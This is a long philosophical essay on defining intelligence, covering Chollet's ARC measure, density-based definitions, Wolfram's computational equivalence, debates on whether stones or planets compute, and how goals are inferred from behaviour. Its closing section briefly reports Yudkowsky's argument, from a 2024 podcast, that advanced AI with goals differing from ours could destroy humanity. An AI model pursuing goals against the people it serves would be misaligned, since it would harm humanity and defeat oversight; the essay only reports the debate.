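*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that the standard for intelligence has to be human. It distinguishes intelligence from skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned to, and can probably learn many other things. A chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers' knowledge or from an enormous amount of practice, and Chollet says developers can "buy" as much skill as they like in this way.

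He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the test differs from what it practised. *E. coli* would presumably do badly on this measure, however good it is at finding food, because its rule for finding food would count as something it knew at the start.

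Chollet uses "generalisation difficulty" to mean the difference between practice and test, and measures it by the length of programs. Suppose the shortest program good enough for the test is 100 bits long. If it takes only 30 bits of instructions to turn the shortest program that does perfectly in practice into the one for the test, the difficulty is 30/100, or 0.3. If the practice program passes the test unchanged, the difficulty is close to zero. These lengths are Kolmogorov complexities, so they also depend on a reference machine.

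Chollet's argument for a human standard begins with the No Free Lunch theorem. It shows that all methods of searching for the best solution do equally well when averaged equally over every possible problem, so a method can only be good at some problems by being worse at others. This applies to human thinking too. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but much worse at finding the longest route, and they can hardly deal with puzzles in four dimensions. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness, which lets athletes do many things our ancestors never did, such as playing basketball, though no amount of it would let them live on Venus.

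A measure of intelligence must specify a range of tasks and how much each one matters, and Chollet says this weighting is subjective. He thinks researchers can currently make meaningful assessments only within the range of tasks relevant to humans. He concludes that a human-centred frame of reference "is not only legitimate, it is necessary".

The argument shows that a measure needs some range of tasks, but not that the range must be human. A biologist could write a set of tasks about chemical gradients and score bacteria on it. Chollet's claim that only human tasks will do is about what researchers can assess, and it may stop being true. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because it doesn't weight all environments equally. But their weights then serve the same purpose as Chollet's valuation of tasks, and the weights depend on the choice of a machine.

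Chollet also wants a test to assume only the knowledge that people are born with. He takes his list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. The list includes a basic sense of number and geometry, the expectation that objects hold together and don't vanish, and the expectation that some objects are agents that pursue goals efficiently. Infants seem to expect this of agents, since they look longer when a ball jumps needlessly. According to Chollet, many other species, especially other primates, share most of this knowledge, so the standard is somewhat less narrowly human than it sounds.

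He used this list as the basis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test now known as ARC-AGI. In each task, the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one.

Scores on this test show whether a system can solve unfamiliar problems of a kind that people can solve. They don't by themselves measure efficiency in Chollet's sense, because they don't include how much knowledge and practice the system used. The test also covers a human range of tasks, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system is intelligent by a standard free of human assumptions, and an octopus could fail the test and still be intelligent by such a standard.

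### Recent attempts at a general definition

Several recent preprints, papers released before peer review, again offer definitions meant to cover all cases. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, points out that programs that generate pictures often have no clear goal or environment, and defines intelligence as the ability to produce new examples of a concept from existing ones. Under this definition, if judges can't tell a program's pictures from genuine ones in a studio's style, to within some margin of error, the program is intelligent to that degree with respect to that style.

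Ng accepts that a species producing offspring is intelligent in this sense. *E. coli* would then qualify by dividing. A flame would seem to qualify too, since it ignites the fuel next to it and so produces more flame. The definition also needs someone to choose the concept and the judges. Ng says concepts become prominent because they suit some environment, such as human needs. That explains why people use the concepts they do, but not which concepts we should use to test a planet for intelligence.

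*On the universal definition of intelligence*, a preprint from January 2026, compares six kinds of definition, including those based on reward and on learning efficiency. It favours prediction, but finds that prediction alone does not adequately explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour. It proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. This reintroduces goals, because we can't tell whether a system has benefited without some idea of what is good for it. The definition is meant for comparing people with AI systems, and "more intelligent" is supposed to mean the same for both as it does when we compare two people. That is reasonable for this purpose, but it offers little help with bacteria or planets.

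Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, tries to do without goals and benefits altogether. This preprint, from April 2026, defines the intelligence density of a system as

log N / C

Here N is the number of independent outputs the system can give in response to different inputs, and C is the length of a complete description of the system. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help describe the other. A system has a high density if it can do many different things and has a short description.

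Multiplication is Choi's main example. A table of single-digit products takes about 700 bits, and another 100 bits of rules, such as those for carrying, are enough to multiply numbers of any length. The density of this system is about 0.08 for ten-digit numbers and 0.8 for hundred-digit numbers, and it keeps rising as the numbers get longer. A system that stored every answer in a table would need a larger table for longer numbers, and its density would fall towards zero. Choi says a system "knows" a subject if its independent outputs can increase without limit while its description stays the same length. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, would give a huge table of answers full credit if it performed well enough.

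Choi says that systems that know a subject produce correct outputs, but the formula only requires outputs to be independent. A program that multiplied two numbers and then added one would always be wrong, but it would have almost the same density as one that multiplied correctly. A program that repeated its input would have an even higher density because it would be shorter.

Choi defines a task as a mapping from inputs to correct outputs, so the task determines what counts as correct. Arithmetic has right answers whatever anyone wants. But for a bacterium or a planet, deciding which output is correct seems to mean deciding what the system is supposed to achieve, which the definition was meant to avoid. Choi also proposes to combine correctness and independence by measuring how easily an output follows from earlier ones. But the answers of the program that always adds one are consistent with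 each other, so comparing each output with earlier ones would not reveal the mistake.

The definition gives rocks and rivers a density of about zero. Choi excludes rivers because changing the slope from 30 to 31 degrees barely changes what the water does, which is flow downhill. But if we recorded the position of every eddy, we might find that a river responds to different arrangements of boulders in many ways, few of them easy to predict from the others.

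Choi acknowledges that density depends on the level of description and compares this to physics, where nuclear physicists and chemists describe the same matter with different variables. Physicists choose a level to suit what they want to explain, but with density the choice can determine whether a river or a bacterium counts as having any intelligence at all. If we describe *E. coli* as coarsely as Choi describes the river, as something that moves towards food, it has only one output and a density of about zero.

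## Is intelligence the same as sophisticated computation?

If we could define intelligence by what a system computes, we wouldn't have to know what it is trying to achieve. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram observes that people usually assume intelligence involves sophisticated computation. He argues that defining intelligence this way would make it extremely common, and that nobody can narrow the definition without bringing human traits back in.

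Wolfram uses "computation" for any process that follows definite rules, whether or not anyone designed it for a purpose. Since the laws of nature are definite rules, even a flowing river performs a computation. The water's starting positions and speeds are the input, and its later positions and speeds are the output.

### A simple rule that can run any program

Wolfram's main evidence comes from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state in steps according to the states of their neighbours. In the simplest kind, the cells form a single row and each cell is either 0 or 1. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of states, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules.

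Under one of them, rule 110, a 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right is a 1. A 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbours are 1s. All other cells stay the same. If we start with a single 1 and leave out the 0s on either side, the next rows are 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. Hundreds of steps later, irregular structures move through repeating patterns and collide.

Matthew Cook, who had worked for Wolfram, proved that rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can, given the right starting row and enough time and space. Almost all the rules proved universal before then were complicated, and most were designed to imitate the parts of electronic computers.

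Wolfram generalised from such results to what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence. He says there is an upper limit to how sophisticated a computation can be, that universal systems reach it, and that nothing in nature, including the human brain, exceeds it. More surprisingly, he also says that almost every process reaches the limit unless its behaviour is obviously simple, like a repeating pattern.

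If the principle is true, turbulent water and a human brain perform equally sophisticated computations. A turbulent explosion and the chemistry inside a bacterium presumably do too. A planet's regular orbit would probably count as obviously simple, unlike its weather.

### Learning, adaptation and abstraction

Most people would say that intelligence requires more than sophisticated computation. Wolfram considers whether the missing part could be learning, adaptation or the ability to handle abstractions. He claims that all three occur in systems that nobody would normally call intelligent.

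In his view, a system learns if its input creates lasting structures that affect what it does later. A river that carves a channel in rock fits this description, because its past flow shaped the channel and the channel directs its future flow. But a rat that learns a maze also gets better at finding the food. To see a similar improvement in the river, we would have to suppose it was trying to do something, such as reach the sea.

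Wolfram thinks adaptation occurs, in a sense, whenever a system comes to satisfy a constraint. For example, a fluid flowing around a complicated object may settle into the pattern that dissipates the least energy. If we put a different object in its way, the fluid will settle into a different pattern.

This example is weaker than it looks. Wolfram himself warns that equations often state a constraint without giving a way to satisfy it, and that we overestimate physical systems if we assume they always satisfy such constraints. For example, *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2014) points out that a soap film can get stuck in an arrangement that is not the shortest network of lines between a set of points, though people often say that it finds the shortest one.

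Wolfram says we can regard features of any computation as abstract representations of its input. For instance, the level of a puddle reflects how much rain has fallen but not where each drop landed. A farmer could use the level to estimate the rainfall, but such an estimate serves no purpose for the puddle.

Wolfram guesses that there is no general notion of true intelligence, and that any workable definition will be tied to rather specific details of human intelligence. We can choose how many details to require. If we require too many, he thinks there is already evidence that nothing else in the galaxy qualifies, because beings so much like us would long ago have colonised it, at least with signals. But he suspects that if we generalise the definition "even quite modestly", we could find other examples.

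Wolfram's three examples don't establish this conclusion, because they show only that learning, adaptation and abstraction are very common if we describe them without mentioning goals. Requiring a system to learn or adapt in order to reach a goal would exclude many of these cases without referring to any human trait. Legg and Hutter's formula, for example, gives an explosion a low score and doesn't refer to people. Wolfram could reply that our idea of a goal is a product of human history, but he would then need a separate argument about goals.

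### The weather as an alien intelligence

In a later essay, *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram imagines a spacecraft that finds a planet covered in complicated swirling patterns. The spacecraft sends out a probe, and the pattern changes slightly. The spacecraft analyses the change and sends another probe, and soon there is a kind of conversation. Most of us would say there was no intelligence on the planet, only physics.

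The spacecraft then returns to Earth and sends a radio signal. Something answers, perhaps a mobile phone mast or an amateur radio operator. We would call this contact with a technological civilisation, but the answer also results from physical processes. According to the Principle of Computational Equivalence, those processes are no more computationally sophisticated than the swirls.

Wolfram thinks the saying that the weather has a mind of its own is less silly than it sounds, because the motion of the air involves computations as sophisticated as those in a human mind. He accepts that there is no obvious way to attribute purposes to the weather, so he calls it an "alien intelligence".

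A definition this broad excludes only things that behave in obviously simple ways. It doesn't distinguish a storm from the meteorologist who forecasts it, though most people would expect a definition of intelligence to do that. In a 2018 interview, Wolfram made the weaker claim that intelligent things must be capable of some level of sophisticated computation. This is more plausible, but it leaves open whether the weather is intelligent, because intelligence may have other requirements.

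### Problems with the principle

Wolfram calls the principle a "bold hypothesis", and the evidence for it is limited. Of the 256 simplest rules, he lists rule 110 and three others as universal, but those three are just rule 110 with left and right swapped, 0 and 1 swapped, or both. He strongly suspects that many other simple rules are universal too. Joho the Blog's *[NKS] Wolfram* (2003), notes on one of his talks, records him discussing how the principle could fail. For example, rule 30, which produces a random-looking pattern from a single 1, might turn out not to be universal.

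Mathematicians might one day settle the question about rule 30, but the general principle is harder to test. Wolfram expects that almost any statement they can readily investigate by traditional methods of proof will be "largely irrelevant" to the true principle. If so, few proofs could count for or against it.

The words "obviously simple" are also a problem, because what is obvious depends on who is looking. Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the starting row is random, every later row looks random too. But there is a shortcut. After 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was 1 at the start. Someone who knew this might call the process obviously simple, but someone who saw only the rows would not. One exception doesn't refute the principle, which is about almost all processes,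 but it suggests that the principle needs a definition of "simple" that doesn't depend on an observer.

Even if the principle is true, being able to run any program is different from running a particular one. A laptop that could play chess is not playing chess while it shows a screensaver. Wolfram acknowledges that universality guarantees only that some starting conditions lead to sophisticated computation. He claims that ordinary starting conditions usually do too, but the universality of rule 110 doesn't establish that. The starting conditions needed to run a chosen program can be very elaborate. Aaronson says in *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* that a universal cellular automaton could in principle run Windows, but probably very slowly and with thousands or millions of cells for each bit.

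Equal computing power also doesn't mean equal ability to reach goals. Two identical laptops can run the same programs, but if one runs a strong chess program and the other runs one that always picks the worst legal move, the second will lose nearly every game to a competent player. Speed matters too, because a player that needs a thousand years to find a good move will run out of time. A system may also be able to work out what to do but be unable to do it. Aaronson distinguishes the ability to compute anything from what he calls physical universality, the ability to bring about any change in a given region of the grid. If intelligence is how well a system reaches goals across varied conditions, the weather could have as much computing power as a brain and still have no intelligence.

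### Can a stone run a program?

Wolfram's argument also assumes that there is a fact about which computation a physical system performs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) describes arguments against this, including one that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1988. It concerns automata, abstract machines with a finite list of states and rules for moving between them. Putnam started from the simple view that a physical system runs an automaton if we can match its physical states to the automaton's states so that their changes of state correspond.

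Suppose a stone warms in the sun and passes through four states, s1 to s4, at 10, 11, 12 and 13 degrees. We want it to run an automaton that goes through the states A, B, A, B. Let A mean "s1 or s3" and B mean "s2 or s4". The stone then goes through A, B, A, B, so on the simple view it has run the automaton.

The same stone can run a different automaton, which goes through the states A, B, C, A, if A means "s1 or s4", B means "s2" and C means "s3". For a longer program, we only need to distinguish more states of the stone. Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical system runs every automaton that has no inputs or outputs. For automata with inputs and outputs, he concluded only that a physical system runs every automaton that would produce the system's outputs from its inputs.

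John Searle made a similar point in 1992 when he said the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. The wall's molecules move in so many ways, he argued, that some pattern among them must have the same structure as the program. In his view, computation is observer-relative, meaning that what an object computes depends on how an observer interprets it. If he is right, it makes no sense to say that the weather and the brain are equally sophisticated computers regardless of how anyone describes them.

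David Chalmers replied that whether something is running a program depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, as well as on what did happen. If the stone were running the first automaton, putting it in state A would always lead to state B. But if someone brought the stone to 10 degrees on a cold night, it would cool to 9 degrees, which is neither A nor B. A computer running WordStar would have responded correctly to keys that nobody pressed, and there is no reason to think the wall would have.

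Chalmers found that this condition alone is too easy to meet for automata without inputs, because any system that contains something like a clock and a dial can meet it. He therefore also requires the separate parts of a program to correspond to separate physical parts. Other philosophers add that we can't invent the matching after the fact, or that states with the same label must be physically similar, which rules out a label that covers 10 and 12 degrees but not 11.

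I think these replies refute the claim that everything computes everything, but not the weaker claim that everything computes something. A stone has some causal structure, so it implements some automaton, though probably an uninteresting one. Chalmers accepts this, and it is all Wolfram needs to call the weather a computer.

Comparing the weather with a brain is still difficult, because one system fits many computational descriptions. A researcher can model a galaxy as a cellular automaton with large or small cells and long or short time steps, and each model describes a different computation. The same problem affects Choi's measure of intelligence, because a river seems to do very little or a great deal depending on how closely we look.

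### Does a planet compute its own orbit?

Wolfram thinks that planets compute, and his essay on alien intelligence refers to "the intrinsic computation done by the planets". In *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, Campbell and Yang defend a similar view. They ask us to imagine God's hand moving the planets to new positions. The planets would still follow the laws of motion from there, so they would reach the right later positions from any starting positions. The planets therefore compute the laws of motion by a standard much like Chalmers's.

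The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that a computer must also have an architecture and an algorithm, and he challenged his opponents to describe the solar system's. In response, Campbell and Yang lay imaginary rulers across the solar system. Each ruler has sections that stand for 0 or 1, so the Earth's position gives a string of digits such as 110000, which might become 011000 a moment later. They describe a modified cellular automaton with rules that turn each string into the next. With enough rulers, they can represent every planet and moon as precisely as they like. The solar system can run only this program, but they argue that Copeland's theory doesn't require a computer to be able to run others.

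Campbell and Yang answer Copeland well, but on their view, saying that a planet computes its orbit seems to add nothing to saying that it obeys the laws of motion. They accept this because they regard computation as a way of describing how causes are organised, and they want that concept for a theory of the mind. They don't mind if it conflicts with the everyday use of the word "computation".

Some philosophers want to preserve the ordinary distinction between calculators, which compute, and planets, which don't. Kersten (2026), in the book review *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini's The Physical Signature of Computation*, says this distinction is harder to justify than one might expect. *Physical Computation* (Piccinini, 2018) presents one attempt, the mechanistic account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this account defines a computer as a mechanism whose function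 is to process things such as strings of digits by following a rule. The rule must not depend on what the strings are made of, so gears or electronic circuits could carry out the same computation.

An advantage of the mechanistic account is that it allows for mistakes. A faulty calculator that displays 5 when someone enters 2 + 2 has failed to do what it is supposed to do. But if a passing star pulled a planet into a different orbit, the planet would not have made a mistake, because following the old orbit was never its function. So on this account, a planet doesn't compute its orbit, although an astronomer's computer does.

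The account needs an explanation of where functions come from. A calculator gets its function from the people who design and use it. Philosophers often explain the functions of an organism's parts by appealing to natural selection or to what helps the organism survive. Campbell and Yang doubt that anyone can develop a satisfactory theory of functions that exist objectively, and call it "heroic" to assume otherwise.

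Horsman and colleagues distinguish calculators from planets by whether something is using them. They define physical computing as using a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract process. To add the binary numbers 01 and 10, for example, a user encodes them as voltages in a circuit, lets the circuit change, and decodes the new voltages as 11. Without a well-tested theory of the circuit, the user is experimenting on it rather than computing with it. Putnam's stone does not compute under this definition because we could label its states only once we knew its temperatures, so the labels could not help us predict anything.

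On this account, a planet left to itself doesn't compute its orbit, because nobody has encoded a problem in it. It doesn't simulate its orbit either, since Horsman and colleagues reject the popular claim that everything simulates itself. But a planet could presumably become a computer without moving any differently. If astronomers wanted to solve an equation of the same form as the one that describes the orbit, they could wait until the planet reached a position that stood for their starting value, then read the answer from its position a month later.

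Horsman and colleagues' definition of computation depends on a user, but the user does not have to be human or conscious, or even have intentions. A computer program that used a calculator would qualify. They also insist that whether something is encoding and decoding is an objective fact, even if it takes some argument to establish, as it did with the dance bees use to communicate.

Sophisticated computation is still a poor basis for defining intelligence. Horsman and colleagues imagine a cat that walks across a keyboard and happens to type a program for solving a differential equation. They say the cat is not solving the equation, because cats lack the knowledge needed to encode one. To apply this test to an unfamiliar system, we would first need some idea of its intellectual abilities. It is also unclear how to apply the test to a brain, since the user who encodes problems in it and decodes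 the answers would seem to be part of the same brain.

Unlike Horsman and colleagues, Piccinini thinks computation does not require representation. But both accounts exclude the planet by appealing to something like a purpose. For Piccinini, a calculator computes because that is its function, while for Horsman and colleagues it computes because something is using it to get an answer. Horsman and colleagues might object to the word "purpose", since their user need not intend anything, but they still have to distinguish using a system from merely interacting with it.

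## Must we recognise a system's goals before we can call it intelligent?

Most people would call a chess player intelligent for giving up a queen to force checkmate, but few would call an eddy in a river intelligent, however much it computes. The obvious difference is that we know what the player is trying to do. Wolfram thinks the search for intelligence elsewhere in the universe depends on this kind of recognition. In his view, systems that compute enough are very common, and the hard part is finding one whose details are similar enough to ours for us to recognise its behaviour as intelligent.

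This suggests that we call a system intelligent when it cares about goals we can recognise. A goal is recognisable if an observer can identify it as something a system might be trying to achieve, even if the observer doesn't share it. For example, people who don't want to own every Peruvian stamp can still recognise that goal in a collector.

### Three readings of the criterion

The criterion describes how people use a word, and it leaves open what recognition has to do with intelligence itself.

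Recognising a system's goals might only be our way of detecting its intelligence. If a distant civilisation sent encrypted radio messages, we would probably miss them, because good encryption makes a message look like random noise to anyone without the key. The senders would still be intelligent, even though we had failed to detect them.

Alternatively, having recognisable goals might be part of what makes a system intelligent, just as a joke is funny only if someone could find it amusing. Intelligence would then be relative to observers. The definition should require only that someone could recognise the system's goals, given enough information. If it required actual recognition, the senders of a coded message would become intelligent on the day we decoded it, which would be strange. The definition is human-centred only if the observer has to be human.

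Finally, recognisable goals might mark the kind of intelligence that matters to us. We might reserve the word "intelligent" for beings we could bargain with, help or fear, because for those purposes we need to know what they want. That would be an openly human choice, like a gardener's choice to call a dandelion a weed, and it would leave open what other intelligence exists.

### What caring adds

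We can explain "cares" in terms of behaviour, although the word suggests feeling. Water tends to run towards the sea, but it will not climb a two-centimetre ridge to reach a steeper valley on the other side. A thirsty goat will climb a hill to reach a stream, go around a fallen tree that blocks its path, and leave good grass behind on the way. An observer can check all this, and measure how much grass the goat will pass up, without knowing whether it feels thirst.

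A system can show some of these signs without others. A thermostat corrects errors in temperature, but it makes no trade-offs to reach its set temperature, because it has no other goal.

*Chess bots do not have goals* argues that a chess program tends towards winning without trying to win. After training, the program gets no reward for winning and no feedback for losing. It has no information that successive boards belong to the same game. If its opponent makes an illegal move, it doesn't protest or cheat in return. It doesn't set traps for weak players or look for more games to win.

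The missing reward is weak evidence that the program doesn't care about winning, since a retired carpenter can still aim to make a table level although nobody pays or corrects him any more. The other observations are better evidence, but they mainly show that the program's concern with winning doesn't extend beyond the game. During a game, a strong program finds an answer to almost any move and will sacrifice its queen for checkmate, so it corrects for disturbances and makes trade-offs. Whether it cares about winning therefore depends on how wide a range of circumstances we consider.

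### The robot that only twitches

If we put no limit on what counts as a goal, everything has one. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah illustrates this with a robot that only twitches, for example because a random number generator controls its motors. Grace (2021) restates his point with a creature that twitches on the ground.

A utility function gives each possible course of events a number for how good it is. We can invent one for the robot that assigns 1 to whatever the robot does at each moment and 0 to anything else it might have done, so the robot gets the highest possible score. If it breaks down at noon, the function assigns 1 to breaking down at noon. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends this to every object in the universe, since each maximises a function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour.

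The robot's function is a worse problem than the empty goal, which values every outcome at zero and so permits any behaviour. We could simply ban the empty goal, but that would not exclude the robot's function. It singles out the robot's actual twitches as the only right behaviour, just as the goal of winning might single out one move in a game of chess.

By contrast, a robot whose goal was to twitch as much as possible would look for electricity and spare parts, because it can't twitch without power or when it's broken. The two robots might behave identically until their batteries ran low, when only this one would look for power. Effort and correction therefore distinguish them, although both maximise a utility function.

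Shah argues that consistency does not rule out a goal such as trading in circles unless we assume in advance which outcomes a system cares about. This matters because some people have hoped that consistency would be enough to show that a system has real goals. Suppose a shopper prefers cherries to apples, bananas to cherries and apples to bananas, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with an apple, the shopper can pay for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple, and end up where they started but three pence poorer. A shopper who wants to keep their money should avoid this, but one who likes trading in circles has no reason to. If we may assign value to whole histories of trades, we can always say that the shopper likes trading in circles.

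Yudkowsky, a writer on AI whose work Shah was answering, replies that training or natural selection would eliminate such goals. Animals that wasted energy running in circles would leave fewer offspring than animals with ordinary ranked desires. This is a good reason to expect an evolved creature to have goals we would find sensible. But the argument depends on how the creature came to exist, so it doesn't help with a system that was neither trained nor evolved.

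### One path, three explanations

A more general remedy is to require a goal to be simpler than a list of everything the system does. "Get to the burrow" is much shorter than a record of every turn a vole makes in a year, while the twitching robot's utility function is as long as the record of its twitches.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that choosing the simplest explanation of a system's behaviour isn't enough to identify its goals. They divide any explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which determines how much the system values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into choices. We see only the choices, so we have to infer both parts at once.

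Suppose a vole comes to three junctions, turns left, right and left, and arrives at its burrow. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Value of the turns it took | Value of the other turns | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agent | 1 each | 0 each | Takes the turn with the highest value |
| Anti-rational agent | −1 each | 0 each | Takes the turn with the lowest value |
| Goalless habit | 0 each | 0 each | Turns left, then right, then left |

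The rational vole wants to be in the burrow and chooses well. The anti-rational vole wants to be anywhere else and always makes the worst possible choice. The third vole wants nothing and follows a routine.

Watching the vole for longer doesn't help us choose between these explanations. If we moved the burrow and the vole went to the new place, the rational and anti-rational explanations would both still fit. The explanation that the vole has a habit of making three turns would fail, but we could replace it with a habit that also covered the new maze. The problem remains even if the observer already knows what the system would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

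Like Legg and Hutter, they measure simplicity by program length. Anyone with a complete explanation of the vole can run it to work out what the vole does, then use a few more instructions to construct any row of the table from that behaviour. So none of the three explanations can be much longer than the shortest complete explanation. The same reasoning applies to a more realistic explanation, which we can turn into its opposite by adding two minus signs, one to the values and one to the planner.

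Armstrong and Mindermann think the explanation of human behaviour that we would accept is longer than these strange ones. People make particular kinds of mistakes, rather than choosing perfectly or at random. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's goals would have to specify how large this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. An acceptable explanation would therefore contain many details that the behaviour alone doesn't determine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim about length as a conjecture and support it mostly with qualitative arguments.

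The results depend on the choice of programming language, just as Legg and Hutter's formula depends on the choice of reference machine. Armstrong and Mindermann require a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. This requirement is plausible, but they leave it to intuition how short the programs must be.

Yet people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. We can't have learned these by observing behaviour alone, because the same behaviour fits other assumptions equally well.

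How much this matters depends on what we mean by a goal. If a goal is an outcome towards which a system directs its behaviour, the vole's goal is the burrow, and saying that the vole is anti-rational and wants to be elsewhere is just an odd way of describing the same thing. Explaining the behaviour as a habit is also less different from explaining it by a goal than it looks. A short program that got the vole home through any maze couldn't be a list of turns, so it would have to include some method for finding the burrow, and "habit" would just be another name for that method.

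The problem is more serious for people because what they want and what they do can differ. Someone who smokes happily and someone who is desperate to stop may buy the same cigarettes. We can't tell from their purchases alone what each of them wants unless we make assumptions about how people fail to do what they want.

### An alien machine

We might be able to recognise intelligence without knowing its goal. In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined landing on an alien planet and finding a machine. Its flexible superconducting cables carry large currents, and dozens of its gears mesh perfectly. He has no idea what the machine is for, but it seems obvious that something intelligent made it.

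This was a problem for Yudkowsky because he thinks of intelligence as the ability to hit a small target among a huge number of possibilities. If we don't know what the aliens were aiming for, we can't tell whether they achieved it, or whether a clump of dirt would have served them just as well.

He answers that we recognise solutions to smaller problems that come up in the pursuit of many different goals. Metal keeps its shape, which is useful to anyone who wants the same thing to keep happening for a long time. Gears carry force from one place to another, whereas most objects that turn against each other would jam or fly apart. Generating force in one place and sending it elsewhere is often efficient, whatever the force is for. So we can see that the gears are good at something, even if we never learn why the aliens wanted it done.

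Yudkowsky's argument about gears assumes that goals have some order. He doesn't claim that gears are useful for every possible goal. An alien whose goals changed completely at every instant would have no use for a durable machine, and its actions would look like the random dots on an untuned television. We also assume this order when we see aliens baking cheesecakes in many places and at many times and conclude that they like cheesecake.

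### Bombs, beetles and beaches

One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that a bomb is a machine for flying apart. If the gears were supposed to scatter, holding together would be a fault, so anyone who praises them for holding together has already guessed their purpose. This is a fair objection to treating durability as good design in general. But a bomb has to stay in one piece until someone sets it off, and its casing and fuse help it do that. Visitors who found an unexploded bomb could recognise the problems its design had solved, although if they found only the crater, they might think a meteorite had made it.

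Other readers noticed a resemblance to William Paley's argument that living things, like a watch, must have a designer. Natural selection also solves problems, but without thinking. Young planthoppers have tiny gears that keep their hind legs in time when they jump. The chrome machine might have evolved too, as the planet's equivalent of a beetle. Meshing gears are therefore good evidence that some process has selected designs that work, but we need more evidence to decide whether that process was intelligent.

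Some readers thought that we recognise machines just by noticing that nature doesn't make them. One compared a heap of mud with a grain of salt in the shape of a perfect dodecahedron. The mud is far more complicated, since an exact copy would need every speck in the right place. But ordinary processes make mud, while salt naturally forms cubes, so the dodecahedron would be much better evidence of a maker. To use this method, we need to know a lot about what forms without a maker. Visitors who had never seen waves might think that someone had rounded the grains of sand on a beach.

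Judgements about what is improbable also depend on where we are. A large cloud of hydrogen will turn into stars on its own, whereas a heap of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen will almost never turn into a person, so people seem more remarkable than stars. On the surface of the Earth, however, a new star would seem far more improbable than a new person, because people are born every second and stars never form there.

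One reader suggested that what impresses us depends on what we find difficult. A species that could catch a ball only by careful thought would regard baseball as a greater sign of intelligence than we do. A species with an inborn grasp of geometry might be no more impressed by a geometrical proof than we are by a crow that can count. These examples cast more doubt on how we rank achievements than on our ability to notice them. Both species could still see that a ball landed in a glove much more often than it would by chance.

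### Is a preference for order human?

The assumption that goals are orderly might itself be a human heuristic. Suppose an alien bakes either a cheesecake or an apple pie each day. If we begin with no preference for order, we treat every possible sequence of thirty days as equally likely. After twenty-nine cheesecakes, only two sequences remain, one ending in a cheesecake and one in a pie. They are still equally likely, so we have learned nothing about what the alien will bake on the thirtieth day.

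The same would be true of an observer of any species. A bee that learns which flowers have nectar also relies on the future being somewhat like the past. Learning from experience therefore requires some preference for order, and a definition of intelligence doesn't become human-centred by relying on that preference.

But this leaves open which kinds of order to expect. Imagine aliens that collect stones whose weights, in their own units, are all prime numbers. Their collection would look like rubble to us. If they couldn't see colour, our sorting of beads into red and blue would look just as random to them. Whether we recognise a goal also depends on our sense of time. We would probably see a fixed purpose in a system that changed its goals every thousand years, and noise in one that changed them every thousandth of a second, even if both kept their goals long enough to achieve them.

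Preferring orderly explanations also can't help us choose between the rational and anti-rational voles, since both explanations are equally orderly. This doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's argument, which requires only that the machine's makers were good at achieving something, as they were under either description. We can therefore often detect competence without being confident about what goal it serves.

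### A splash of paint

Wolfram is more pessimistic about detecting purpose. He says we can recognise the animals in Stone Age cave paintings because our visual system picks out the same features as the painters' did. But someone who sees a splash of paint can hardly ever tell whether it is meant as abstract art without knowing a good deal about the culture it came from.

He compares this to recognising sophisticated computation, which he says we notice most readily in systems like rule 110 because they happen to compute in a way that looks somewhat like our own. If he is right, the systems we easily recognise as computing are a sample biased towards those that work somewhat as we do, and the systems we easily recognise as purposeful may be too.

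Gears and paint differ in how their purposes relate to physics. An alien engineer could check whether a gear transmits force, because that depends on its shape and material. Whether a splash of paint is art depends on what somebody meant by it, and the paint doesn't need to perform any physical function. Even so, an alien who found the splash in a gallery might infer from the stretched canvas, fade-resistant pigment and frame that somebody wanted this particular splash to last. The alien could learn that it had a purpose without learning that the purpose was art.

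Wolfram's examples therefore support the view that we detect intelligence by recognising purposes, and that we probably miss a lot of it. They don't show that a painting lacks a purpose, or has an incomplete one, when nobody recognises it, because the painter meant something by the splash whether or not anyone else works out what.

### The 2024 conversation

In MLST's podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity because its goals might differ from ours. Wolfram questioned whether AI systems would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky feared.

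*Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a listener's account, reports that Wolfram at first got stuck on what "wanting" is and whether it is a mistake to use such a human word for machines. Later he was willing to talk more abstractly about systems that steer towards goals. He seemed to compare the range of possible goals to the range of possible mollusc shells, each of which ends up with a story about its use. The comparison fits his doubts about purpose, because if we can find a story for any shell, we learn little about a shell from its story.

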